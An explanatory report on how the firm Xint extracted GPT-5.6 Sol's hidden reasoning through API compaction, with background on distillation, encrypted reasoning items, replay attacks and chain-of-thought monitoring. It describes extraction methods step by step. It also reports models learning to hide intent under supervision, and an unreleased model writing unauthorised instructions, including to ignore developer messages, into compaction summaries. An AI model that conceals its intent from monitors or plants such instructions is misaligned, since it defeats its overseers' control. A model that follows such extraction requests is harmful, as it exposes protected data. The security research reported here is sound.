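# Distillation risk from Xint's October 2026 extraction of OpenAI reasoning traces

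## What are reasoning traces, distillation and compaction?

On 26 October 2026, the security firm Xint announced that its researchers had used a flaw in OpenAI's API to read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from users. The API is the interface through which customers' software sends requests to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had fixed the flaw three days before the announcement. Until then, according to *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026), the flaw allowed "large-scale distillation" of state-of-the-art models, meaning that a rival could have collected such reasoning in bulk and trained its own model on it.

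### What a reasoning model writes before it answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on all the text before it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the current one fails.

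This preliminary writing is the model's raw reasoning, also known as its reasoning trace or chain of thought. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, it can range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. Customers pay for these tokens at the same rate as for visible output, even though the API never shows them. Customers can request a reasoning summary, which is a shortened account of the raw reasoning that a model also writes. After reasoning, the model writes its final answer.

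An invented problem that illustrates the difference is to find how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, but not both.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | Multiples of 3 up to 100: 33. Multiples of 5: 20. Total 53. Some are multiples of both, so of 15: 15, 30, 45, 60, 75, 90, that's 6. 53 − 6 = 47. Check on 1 to 15: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 qualify, so 6. My method gives 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. Off by one. It still counts 15 once, and 15 shouldn't count at all. So subtract the overlap twice. 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, good. 33 + 20 − 12 = 41. |
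| Reasoning summary | I'm counting the multiples of 3 and of 5, then taking out the numbers divisible by both. Those have to come out twice, because each appears in both counts. |
| Final answer | 41 |

The summary describes the method correctly. It leaves out the intermediate figures, the wrong total of 47, and the small test case that exposed the error, so a reader would not know there had been an error.

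A reasoning summary can be longer than the answer. In the sample output in OpenAI's guide, the model answers a question about the capital of France in six words, but the summary is a paragraph long, and part of it is about whether to mention the city's history and art.

### What a student model learns from each form

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, describes it as a cheap way to move capabilities from a large model into a smaller one with little loss of performance. A company that owns the teacher can also train the student on the teacher's internal activations or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible token, but an outsider usually has only the teacher's text.

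Text is enough for supervised fine-tuning, which is further training of a model to reproduce given example texts. The training process tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the question and y is the example text that the student should learn to produce. The sum runs over the tokens of y, where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is all the tokens before it. The term p(y_t | x, y_<t) is the probability that the student currently assigns to the correct next token, given the question and the example text so far. If that probability is 1, its logarithm is zero and the token adds nothing to the loss. The lower the probability, the more the token adds. Training adjusts the student's parameters over many examples to reduce the loss.

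The formula does not include the teacher's parameters, so anyone with enough pairs of x and y can compute the loss and train on it. This is why a model's outputs are worth guarding.

Now suppose that y is the answer alone. Treating "41" as a single token, the sum has one term:

L = −log p(41 | x)

If the student initially gives 41 a probability of one in fifty, the loss is about 3.9 (using natural logarithms), and training pushes the probability up. The student could learn a general method for counting overlapping sets or memorise that this question goes with this number, and the loss on this one example can be equally low either way. Thousands of similar questions would make memorising harder and favour the general method. Even then, the student would have to work out the method from answers alone and do the whole calculation internally before writing its first token.

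Suppose instead that y is the raw reasoning r followed by the answer a. The loss splits into two parts:

L = −Σ log p(r_t | x, r_<t) − log p(a | x, r)

In the example above, the sum over r has more than a hundred terms, and many of them teach the student a small step. After "Multiples of 3 up to 100:" the student has to predict 33, which takes one division. After "53 − 6 =" it has to predict 47. When it reaches the answer, its input already contains "33 + 20 − 12 =", so even a weak student may give 41 a probability close to 1. Training on raw reasoning thus replaces one hard prediction with a series of easier ones. This also helps when the student is used after training, because it has learned to write out such steps and can read its own intermediate results when it gets to the answer.

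The dead ends are useful too, because they show how to recover from a mistake. A student trained only on tidy solutions practices continuing only from correct text. In use, it will sometimes write something false, and its training will have included no examples of what to write next. The raw reasoning in the table includes one, where the model tests a smaller case, finds that the result is off by one, works out why and fixes it. Becker says this is why raw reasoning makes "far better training data" than final answers.

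The mistaken 47 is a target in the loss like any other token, so a student trained on the whole trace learns to imitate the mistake as well as the correction. A longer trace helps only if the extra tokens contain something useful to learn. Padding would add terms to the sum, but the student would learn very little from it.

A summary plus an answer falls somewhere in between. The student would learn from the table's summary that the overlap is subtracted twice, but it would still have to get from there to 41 without the arithmetic. OpenAI reported an experiment on this kind of difference in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, students with exact traces outperformed students with summaries.

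Distillation has legitimate uses. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, and developers also distill openly available models whose licences permit it. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, an essay by the researcher Nathan Lambert, calls distillation an industry standard. It cites Nvidia's Nemotron models, which derive in large part from Chinese open-weight models, and the Olmo models, which Lambert's own institute builds with help from both open and closed models. The position is less clear for closed models. Their terms of service generally forbid customers from using the outputs to build competing products, but the companies have seldom enforced this.

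Adversarial distillation is distillation without the permission of the teacher's owner, usually in breach of those terms. The definition in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* covers unauthorised training on a model's ordinary outputs as well as on its reasoning, so a rival can commit adversarial distillation without seeing a hidden trace. Lambert prefers to call the extraction of hidden reasoning jailbreaking (getting a model to act against its safeguards) or abuse, and warns that calling it distillation will make a technique that academics and small companies depend on seem criminal. That worry seems fair, though the companies themselves now commonly use the term "adversarial distillation".

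### Why customers hold a copy they cannot read

OpenAI can protect raw reasoning in some conversations by keeping it on its own servers. The company stores the exchange, and the customer's next request only refers to the previous response. But many customers do not want their conversations stored. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the company promises eligible customers not to keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request.

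A language model has no memory of its own between requests, so each new request has to contain the whole conversation so far. It also has to contain the model's earlier reasoning if the model is to continue from it. This comes up constantly when a model uses tools. For example, a model reasons about a bug, calls a tool to read a file, and stops. The customer's software fetches the file and sends a new request, and the model should then continue from where it was instead of working everything out again. Because the server has kept nothing, the customer's software has to send the reasoning back, but OpenAI does not want the customer to read it.

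The encrypted reasoning item solves this. It works as follows:

1. The model writes its raw reasoning, and then an answer or a request for a tool.
2. The server encrypts the raw reasoning and returns the result to the customer, next to the readable output.
3. The customer's software keeps the encrypted item and sends it back, unopened, with the rest of the conversation and the next message.
4. The server decrypts the item and places the raw reasoning in the model's input.

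OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, sends all its requests this way, partly to support customers with zero data retention (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). For these customers, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) lists three purposes of the encrypted item: keeping the reasoning secret, sparing the provider from storing it, and stopping customers from tampering with it to steer the model. The cryptographer Matthew Green tested the tamper protection on the items that OpenAI and Anthropic return, and found that changing any of the encrypted text produced an error (*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, 2026). Much else about the scheme is inferred from outside. Panfilov and colleagues found that, as of July 2026, no provider had published a detailed description of its cryptography.

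The server must decrypt the reasoning in step 4 because the model can't use ciphertext. So on each turn that draws on earlier reasoning, the model's input contains the raw text in readable form. Encryption protects the text on the customer's machine and in transit to and from it. After decryption, the text stays secret only if the model doesn't repeat it in its visible output, or if any filters the provider has added catch it when the model does.

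This kind of encryption can show that an item is genuine and unaltered, but not necessarily that it belongs to the conversation it appears in. Sending an encrypted item to a conversation or model other than the one it came from is called replay. Binding prevents replay by tying the item to its conversation or model, so that the server rejects it anywhere else. Panfilov and colleagues note that providers have a reason to make binding less strict, because portable items let a customer switch models in the middle of a task without losing the reasoning so far.

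### Why long tasks need compaction

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one request, counting both input and output. A person chatting with a model may never reach the limit, but an agent, meaning a model that works in a loop with tools, easily can. Each file it opens and each test it runs adds text to the conversation, and the whole conversation goes into the next request. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. At 1,000 tokens per result, 250 calls would fill a 250,000-token window, even without the model's own output.

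In compaction, a model shrinks a long conversation into a short item that replaces most of the history in later requests. Cutting off the oldest part of the conversation would also make room, but that part often includes the task. In an early version of Codex, the user gave a command, the model wrote a readable summary, and the summary became the start of the new conversation. OpenAI later built compaction into the API, which now returns an encrypted compaction item that the customer stores and sends back like an encrypted reasoning item. Customers can request compaction directly or let it start automatically when the conversation passes a set length, which is 200,000 tokens in the sample code of OpenAI's compaction guide.

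Compaction greatly shortens a conversation. In *GhostCompact*, an earlier Xint post about a billing error, Becker (2026) worked with conversations of 100,000 to 272,000 tokens and compaction items of 1,000 to 5,000. Compaction at that ratio loses most of the detail, so an agent that later needs the exact wording of a file must reopen the file.

According to OpenAI's guide, a compaction item carries forward the important parts of the earlier state and reasoning. If the item were readable, it could reveal some of what the encrypted reasoning items conceal, which is reason enough to encrypt it. An encrypted reasoning item is a copy of text the model has already written, but to make a compaction item, a model has to read the conversation, including the decrypted reasoning, and write something new. OpenAI does not document how it does this. How much raw reasoning the item contains depends on what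 the model writes at this step. Xint's term "compaction smuggling" comes from this step and refers to getting raw reasoning out of OpenAI's protection inside a compaction item.

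## Why does OpenAI hide the raw chain of thought?

OpenAI has withheld raw reasoning from users since it released o1 in September 2024. It gave its reasons in the o1 announcement and added another reason in 2026, after distillation had become a public dispute. Only some of these reasons concern rivals, and a leak like the one Xint found does little to undermine the others.

### The reasons OpenAI gave in 2024

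OpenAI said it had weighed factors including "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of ...". It did not explain what it meant by user experience. Presumably most people who ask a question want the answer, not thousands of words of false starts. That is a good reason to show a summary by default, but a poor reason to refuse the full text to a customer who asks for it. DeepSeek showed ordinary users the raw reasoning of its R1 model from January 2025, so a consumer product can evidently work that way.

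OpenAI did not explain what it meant by competitive advantage either. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, published on the day of the release, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) took this to mean that OpenAI did not want others to train models on reasoning it had invested in. Later testimony to a US Senate committee fits his reading. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) testified that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all judged that distillation by Chinese companies breached their terms of service, because the aim was to train directly competing models.

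Most of the passage is about monitoring. OpenAI wrote that raw reasoning makes it possible to "read the mind" of the model and, for example, look for signs that it is manipulating the user. This works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI said it could not train the reasoning to comply with its policies or to please users.

Suppose OpenAI penalised a model in training whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating on a task. The penalty would equally favour not cheating and cheating without mentioning it. In later research on models in the same class as o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI found that models often openly state plans to cheat, for example by writing "Let's hack", and that a second language model can read the reasoning and flag these plans. But it also found that when developers supervise the reasoning strongly and directly, models can learn to hide their intent and carry on misbehaving.

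The same freedom makes the text unfit to show. OpenAI trains its models to keep dangerous instructions, insults and much else out of their answers. Reasoning that is exempt from this training may contain any of these. A model that is about to refuse a dangerous request may first write down some of the dangerous information while working out what the user wants. Panfilov and colleagues report in their abstract, reprinted in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026), that the reasoning they extracted contained hazardous information even where the visible answer had refused the request.

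If OpenAI showed users the raw chain of thought, it would come under pressure to clean it up. The obvious way to do that is to train the model to produce cleaner reasoning, but this would make the reasoning unreliable for monitoring. Showing a summary avoids the problem because OpenAI can train or filter the summary as strictly as it likes without changing the raw reasoning.

The rule against training is less clear than it sounds, though. In the same announcement, OpenAI says it taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them. On a set of difficult harmful prompts, 71% of GPT-4o's responses were safe, compared with 93% of o1-preview's. Teaching a model to reason about rules must affect what it writes while reasoning. Perhaps OpenAI was willing to teach the model what to consider, but not to penalise it for what it then wrote. OpenAI doesn't specify in the announcement which kinds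 of training the rule excludes.

OpenAI also made its case for monitoring conditional on the reasoning being "faithful and legible". That condition looked fairly secure in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this difficulty as reassuring, since a model that can't easily control the text can't easily use it to mislead a monitor. That September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind the new model's better performance also made it reveal less of its thinking. When less of a model's thinking appears in the text, there is less to gain from keeping that text fit for monitoring, and less for a rival to copy.

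### The safety argument of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI opened *Combatting adversarial distillation* with a section headed "Why distillation is a safety issue". Some skills are dual-use, meaning they can be used for good or harm. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who want to break in. A model that assists with biology research could also assist someone trying to make a harmful pathogen. OpenAI's models have safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests, but a student model that copies the skill may have none. The fullest news account of this argument is *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

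According to the Frontier Model Forum, a distilled model can remain a good programmer and pick up almost none of its teacher's safety training. This is plausible given how a student learns. Suppose a distiller asks the teacher, thousands of times, to find and repair flaws in code that the distiller owns. These requests are legitimate, so the teacher has no reason to refuse them. The resulting training examples contain many flaws and no refusals, and nothing in the student's loss pushes it to refuse. The distiller could delete any refusals that did turn up. It could also add its own safety training, but it would have to choose to do so and pay for it.

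OpenAI concluded from an experiment with student models that large amounts of full reasoning, even from permitted work, can teach a student skills it can apply well beyond that work. If so, the teacher's refusals give little protection against distillation, because the distiller never has to make a request that the teacher would refuse.

The Frontier Model Forum had made this argument before OpenAI, earlier in the year, and in October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) complained that distillation lets developers copy advanced capabilities without building matching safeguards. OpenAI's post also applies the argument to national security. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that the company warned that foreign actors could reproduce what US companies had developed and deploy it without comparable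 safeguards. OpenAI supports tighter export controls on chips and legislation that would let the US government sanction foreign actors who do this.

How much this matters depends on what people can get elsewhere. 日本時事新聞 also reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to be more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor. People who run such a model themselves can train away its refusals. Distillation adds to the danger to the extent that it gives such models stronger skills sooner.

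### Which reasons depend on secrecy from rivals

OpenAI can still monitor the chain of thought if another company has a copy, because monitoring depends on OpenAI reading the reasoning and leaving it alone in training. A leak would interfere with monitoring only if it led OpenAI to start cleaning up the reasoning in case outsiders read it. Extraction by a security firm also does not raise the same concern as showing users unfiltered text, because extracting GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning does not by itself show it to ordinary ChatGPT users.

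Protecting OpenAI's competitive advantage and preventing the harm described in the 2026 safety argument both require keeping the raw chain of thought from anyone who might train a student model on it. OpenAI's wording often covers both reasons. In its September 2026 post about a campaign it had disrupted, OpenAI said that extracted reasoning can help others "reproduce the model's capabilities". That would hurt OpenAI's business and, if the others are careless, the public too.

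OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning on every subject, even for harmless questions such as the capital of France. This suggests that dangerous skills are not its only concern, because if they were, it could show the reasoning on harmless subjects and withhold it only on cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI could reply that skills carry over from one subject to another, and that any filter for sorting subjects would make mistakes. But a commercial motive, which OpenAI named in 2024, explains the blanket policy more simply.

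Safety is also the easier argument to make in public. *Distilling the arguments down*, an essay on AI and copyright, describes how AI companies complained in early 2025 that DeepSeek had distilled their models. Critics pointed out that the companies had trained on other people's work without permission, and the backlash was strong enough that the companies quickly stopped complaining in public. That experience gives them an incentive to talk about safety instead of property. This doesn't make the safety argument wrong, because OpenAI's motives don't affect whether student models pick up dangerous skills without the refusals.

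### How other providers came to hide it

Google initially displayed the raw reasoning of an experimental Gemini model. *Distilling the arguments down* describes how a Stanford group used such traces to train a small version of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The group did not have to bypass any protection to get them. Google later replaced the raw text with summaries. The order of events fits a commercial motive, but it does not prove that this group's work, or distillation in general, prompted the change.

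Anthropic made a similar change, showing the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and hiding it in later models. By August 2026, according to Panfilov and colleagues, leading providers generally hid their models' reasoning to protect intellectual property and limit information leaks.

Companies that release their models' weights cannot hide the raw chain of thought. For example, anyone who runs DeepSeek's R1 on their own computer can read every token it writes.

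### The case against hiding

As soon as o1 came out, Willison objected to paying for hidden text. OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 reasoning tokens for a suitable prompt. If the model used them all and gave a 500-token answer, about 98% of the billed output would be hidden. Willison wrote that, for a developer who relies on transparency, hiding the reasoning was "a big step backwards". O'Shei made the same complaint about paying two years later, and by then protecting the reasoning had also begun to create extra software work for some developers.

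OpenAI admitted in 2024 that its decision had disadvantages. To make up for them, it offered the summary and trained the model to repeat useful ideas from the reasoning in the answer. These measures help customers understand an answer, but they are less useful for finding out why an answer is wrong, because the summary may leave out the mistake. OpenAI could fairly defend charging for hidden tokens on the grounds that customers are paying for computation, and a hidden token costs as much to produce as a visible one. But customers can't tell whether the model used 25,000 tokens making progress or repeating itself.

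The loss is more serious with agents, which can do damage before anyone reads their final answer. If an agent tidying up a company's database writes in its reasoning that an old table looks unused and that it will delete it, someone who can read this has a chance to step in. O'Shei concedes that raw reasoning is not fully reliable, but argues that it is often the first sign of an agent going wrong, and that without it a bad process runs longer before anyone notices. OpenAI's own *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) supports this, reporting that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. Apart from the summaries, customers have only the actions and outputs to monitor.

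OpenAI would probably reply that it does its own monitoring of the reasoning, which it describes as one layer of its defences, alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review. That monitoring may catch an agent that tries to deceive someone, but it would probably not catch one that deletes the table, because only the customer knows that the table matters. In principle, OpenAI could run a customer's own monitor on OpenAI's servers and send back only a warning, which would give the customer much of the benefit and keep most of the text secret.

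Customers also cannot check what an encrypted reasoning item contains about them. A model may copy a name or a password from the conversation into its reasoning. A developer who later publishes a log of the session can delete the password from the readable part, but cannot find or remove the copy in the encrypted part. Panfilov and colleagues recovered personal data and credentials from encrypted items in public logs. OpenAI could reasonably advise customers to guard an encrypted item as carefully as the conversation it came from, but a customer who sees only ciphertext may not realise that it contains anything sensitive.

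Hiding the raw chain of thought also deprives outside researchers of evidence. When OpenAI reports that its models struggle to control their reasoning, other people cannot freely examine the raw text behind the finding. They can study open-weight models, but those may reason differently. OpenAI publishes its own evaluations, and it could let selected researchers read raw reasoning under a confidentiality agreement. That would let them check a particular claim, but it would not help a researcher who noticed a model behaving oddly in everyday use and wanted to read what it had written just before.

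## What did Xint find, and how did it get past the earlier fix?

Xint's discovery followed two others. In May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green reported in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that encrypted reasoning items still worked when he replayed them outside their original conversations. In August, Panfilov and colleagues published how to use such replays to read the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI then blocked replay into a different model. Before the end of the month, Xint found that compaction could get around this block.

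### Green's replays

An AI agent that Green was setting up produced an error message about a signature on the model's thinking, and he spent a weekend finding out why the thinking was signed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers rejected every item he altered, so he tried sending back unaltered items in places where they didn't belong.

The servers accepted reasoning items in the wrong position, in a new conversation, and even in a conversation on a different account. OpenAI's items also worked with models other than the one that had written the reasoning, although Anthropic's models were more restrictive. Green concluded that each company was probably using a single key for all its customers' reasoning. This matters to customers with zero data retention because the security of the copy they hold would depend on a key that also protects everyone else's.

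A server could accept an item without showing its contents to the model, and most of the replays had no visible effect. But in one test, Green had a model reason about a social security number, then sent the encrypted item to a new conversation on another account. GPT-5.5 gave the same number there without being prompted to, so it was evidently reading the replayed text.

Green could not make a model recite that text on demand. He asked a model to think about a secret without revealing it, then tried to get the secret out in a second conversation. The models mostly still obeyed the original instruction. He suspected that some wording would work, and published partly so that others could look for it.

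Green had more luck with the length of the items, which encryption doesn't hide. A model that reasons for longer produces a longer item, so if the amount of reasoning depends on a secret, the length reveals something about that secret. He used this to extract test secrets that he had told a model to keep. Researchers could later also check recovered reasoning against the length of the items.

Green reported the replays and the length leak to both companies. OpenAI said it could not reproduce his results, and he sent his scripts too late to change that. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its developer documentation. Green found Anthropic's answer reasonable but still advised both companies to stop items from working across conversations and accounts. At that point he could move hidden text around but not read it at will, so it is understandable that neither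 company treated the report as urgent.

### How Stolen Thoughts read the hidden text

On 11 August, Green updated *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* to credit Panfilov and colleagues with turning his idea into "a real working attack". They ran their tests in early July, and their paper is also known as Stolen Thoughts.

Xint got past Green's difficulty by asking a different model. AI companies train their best models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, and may also filter what those models write. Their cheaper models often have weaker defences. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, describes three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper option; and Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient. An attacker could give Sol an ordinary problem that it had no reason to refuse, keep the encrypted reasoning item, and then get Luna to copy out its contents.

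This depended on which models could read each other's items. In the tests, any Gemini model could read the reasoning of any other. The same was true of the Claude models, except that only Fable 5 could read Fable 5's reasoning. OpenAI was stricter, allowing only GPT-5.6 models to read GPT-5.6 reasoning, though those models could also read reasoning from earlier generations. Luna was therefore the weakest model that could read Sol's reasoning, and it had some safeguards of its own. Getting full traces out of Luna took several workarounds, whereas a single fixed request was enough for Anthropic's small model, Haiku 4.5.

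Xint had never seen the original reasoning, so it checked the recovered text by comparing lengths. The API reports how many reasoning tokens it is billing for, and Xint assumed that this count was exact. Xint gave 17 models 120 problems each from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and recovered the reasoning for each problem. It measured the length of the recovered text by sending it as ordinary input to the model that had written it. If the API had reported 2,000 reasoning tokens and the recovered text also came to 2,000, the ratio of the two lengths was 1.00.

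Panfilov and colleagues report that the median ratio was 1.00 for all three companies, in a summary written by co-author Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Snyk. Depending on the company, 82% to 89% of the traces came within 5% of their original length.

This is strong evidence that the weaker models were not just summarising. The recovered text was about five times as long as the summaries the companies provide, so a summary of the usual kind would have had a ratio nearer 0.2. It also seems unlikely that a model inventing plausible reasoning would hit the right length so often. But a rewording of about the same length, or a trace with a few wrong words, would still pass the test. The Snyk summary says that the recovered text "can be treated as the original", but the evidence better supports the paper's more careful statement that the authors cannot completely verify every token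 without the original.

Some of the recovered passages are also unlike anything a model would write for a reader. In one example, Claude Opus 4.8 works on a geometry problem from a 2025 mathematics competition. In the recovered reasoning, it recognises the problem and gives the correct answer, 60, before doing any work. A weaker model making up an explanation would have had little reason to begin with an answer from memory. The official summary describes an orderly calculation with triangles and does not mention that the model recognised the problem or gave the answer first. The paper reports a considerable number of such misleading summaries.

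From 315,320 encrypted reasoning items in public logs, the authors also recovered 182 credentials and 367 pieces of personal information.

### What OpenAI's August block checked

All the companies acknowledged the report, and the reported attacks then stopped working. Becker writes that Xint tried the method itself in August and could no longer obtain OpenAI's reasoning traces with it.

Two accounts differ on what had changed. According to the Panfilov and colleagues summary, the companies had largely solved the problem by checking reasoning items more strictly, for example by making an item valid only for the model and conversation that produced it. According to Becker, OpenAI's measures only blocked replay into a different model.

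Becker's account is probably the better guide to what OpenAI did. Xint tested OpenAI's system after the change and found a weakness that depended on how the new check worked. The Snyk summary covers several companies and gives binding to the conversation only as an example, so it may be describing another company's fix.

Even the narrower check was a sensible response to Stolen Thoughts, which relied on a weaker model to read the text. If only Sol can read Sol's reasoning, an attacker has to get Sol to recite it, and Sol has the refusal training that the earlier attack avoided.

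In their paper, Panfilov and colleagues proposed binding each item more tightly, to its user and conversation and even to the exact text that came before it. They warned that companies might then have to redesign compaction and model switching. Compaction replaces old text, so an item that is valid only after that text would stop working. They had therefore already identified compaction as a problem for binding, but they were worried that binding would break compaction, whereas Xint found that compaction could defeat a weaker form of binding.

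### Why compaction got around the block

When a customer asked for compaction, the step ran on the same model that had produced the reasoning. Sol's encrypted reasoning therefore went back to Sol, as it would on the next turn of an ordinary conversation. The block applied only to reasoning sent to a different model, so it did not prevent this.

Letting Sol read the reasoning at this point made sense, because carrying earlier thinking forward can greatly improve a model's work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of puzzle games. In one game, no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got beyond the first level under the official set-up. Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between turns and turned on compaction. OpenAI changed both settings together, so the result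 does not show how much compaction contributed, but it explains why OpenAI would want to keep reasoning in long tasks.

The error came in the next two steps. First, the compaction step followed the customer's instructions about what to write, so a customer could ask for the reasoning instead of a summary. Second, other models could read the resulting compaction item. Becker reports that Xint gave the item to GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, two older models, and that both repeated its contents as plain text. OpenAI's filters on the process did not stop the extraction.

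| Encrypted item | Period in 2026 | Models that could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Sol's reasoning item | July, before the block | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna |
| Sol's reasoning item | After the August block | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Compaction item containing Sol's reasoning | Until the fix of 23 October | At least GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o |

Compaction items were therefore less restricted than reasoning items had been even before August. In July, an attacker could not send Sol's reasoning items to any model older than the GPT-5.6 family. Compaction items could carry the same reasoning to a model that OpenAI released in 2024.

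It helps if compaction takes instructions, because a customer often knows better than the model what a long task will need later, such as the names of the tests that are still failing. Letting other models read the result makes it easier to switch models halfway through. But OpenAI had attached its restriction to the reasoning item, and compaction moved the text into a new item that did not carry the restriction.

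If the compaction item had kept the restriction, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could not have read it. An attacker would have had to go back to persuading Sol, which would have been harder, though perhaps not impossible. Panfilov and colleagues had argued in August that encrypted reasoning is only "semi-hidden" unless the model can resist every attempt to extract it, because the model has to read its earlier reasoning. Xint drew a similar lesson from compaction. It warned that any step on the server that reads the decrypted text and follows the user's instructions could leak reasoning, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Let Researchers Bypass Hidden Reasoning Protections* (2026).

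Xint had learned how compaction behaved from GhostCompact, a billing error it also found in August. Its researchers were changing their own agent software to use a different form of compaction when they noticed the charges looked wrong. In a controlled test, Becker writes, OpenAI billed about 200,000 tokens of input as 300. Xint found that the error could be used for more than cheap summaries, because the compaction step would carry out almost any task on the text it was given, and a cheap model could then read out the result. To demonstrate this, the firm built a tool that used compaction to look for security flaws in source code. The tool found real ones, including one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

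Compaction smuggling was a small extension of GhostCompact. It was still unclear whether the text being compacted could include hidden reasoning, and whether the August block would stop the attack.

OpenAI had its own evidence that a compaction item could contain more than a faithful summary. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a September report in which OpenAI discussed an unreleased model it was training. In rare cases, the model had written unauthorised instructions into its own compaction summaries, including one to ignore messages from the developer. This problem differs from the one Xint found, since nobody was trying to extract reasoning, but in both cases the model put something into a compaction item that OpenAI did not want there, and the item carried it into later work.

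OpenAI's server decrypted the reasoning as part of its normal work, so Xint extracted it without finding the key or breaking the encryption. OpenAI gave a similar account of the July 2026 campaign to extract its models' reasoning, saying the operators manipulated the models and did not break the encryption.

### How good Xint's evidence is

Xint tested the method on its own mathematics and algorithm puzzles. Becker prints part of the trace recovered for one puzzle, a small, randomly generated case of a Codeforces problem that Panfilov and colleagues had also used. The puzzle gives six groups of three numbers, such as (4, 4, 4) and (4, 4, 3), and the task is to count the pairs of groups that differ in exactly one position. The recovered text lists the six groups, compares them, and counts four pairs. It then raises a doubt about the definition, concludes that its reading is probably right,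 and notes that the answer needs explaining.

Checking all fifteen possible pairs confirms that four is correct. But a correct answer is weak evidence that the text is Sol's original reasoning, because a good model could solve such a small puzzle again from scratch. Xint designed the test to stop the compaction step from re-solving the puzzle.

The style of the text is better evidence. It begins "We need solve. Need enumerate triples positions", and continues to omit small words and sometimes break grammar. A model writing for a reader would normally use complete sentences. Panfilov and colleagues had found similar writing when they recovered reasoning from OpenAI's models using a different method, and noted that it seemed more common there than in Claude or Gemini. The doubt about the definition also looks like something a summary would have left out. None of this settles the matter, because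 Sol wrote both the reasoning and the compaction item, and it could have slipped into the same style when asked to reproduce its own notes.

For this run, Becker gives three token counts:

| Stage | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Original reasoning item | 405 |
| Compaction item | 612 |
| Text read out by each of the two older models | 609 |

The last two numbers are nearly the same, which suggests that the older models read out almost everything in the compaction item. The increase from 405 to 612 is harder to interpret, because compaction is meant to shorten text and here the item was about 50% longer than the original reasoning. Formatting probably accounts for much of the increase, since it can add tokens without adding words. Different models may also divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

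These counts are therefore weaker evidence than the ones in the Stolen Thoughts paper. Panfilov and colleagues had the source model count the recovered text, so a ratio of 1.00 meant that the text was as long as the original. Xint's two counts, 609 and 405, do not measure length in the same way. They still make it unlikely that the compaction step summarised the reasoning, because a summary should have been shorter, but they do not rule out that it changed some of the words.

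Xint's other check was to have GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o read the same compaction item, and both returned the same text. The two models would be unlikely to skip the same line or misread a number in exactly the same way, so the agreement is good evidence that they copied accurately. They don't seem to have tidied up the text either, given how ungrammatical it still is. But Sol wrote the compaction item, and if it reworded a sentence while doing so, both models would have repeated the reworded sentence.

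The Hacker News reports that Xint had no original to compare with and said it could not prove that the text was word for word the model's real reasoning. Only OpenAI could make that comparison, because it can decrypt the first item.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on how the text will be used. A researcher studying whether Sol conceals its intentions would need the exact words, because a small change could remove the sentence that mattered. Someone training a student model would mostly want the sequence of steps, including the failed attempts, and light rewording would preserve that. Compaction would be a more serious problem for a distiller if it had dropped some of the failed attempts, but the token counts show no sign of heavy cutting.

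The method worked at every setting that Xint tried for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. These ranged from minimal to maximum. The long traces that a model writes at high effort on hard problems are likely to be the most valuable to a rival. However, the run with published token counts had a trace of only 405 tokens. A model has more chances to skip or shorten something in a trace of 20,000 tokens, so the accuracy of the short example may not carry over to long ones. Panfilov and colleagues tested the accuracy of their own method more thoroughly, with 120 problems per model and traces of up to about 12,000 tokens.

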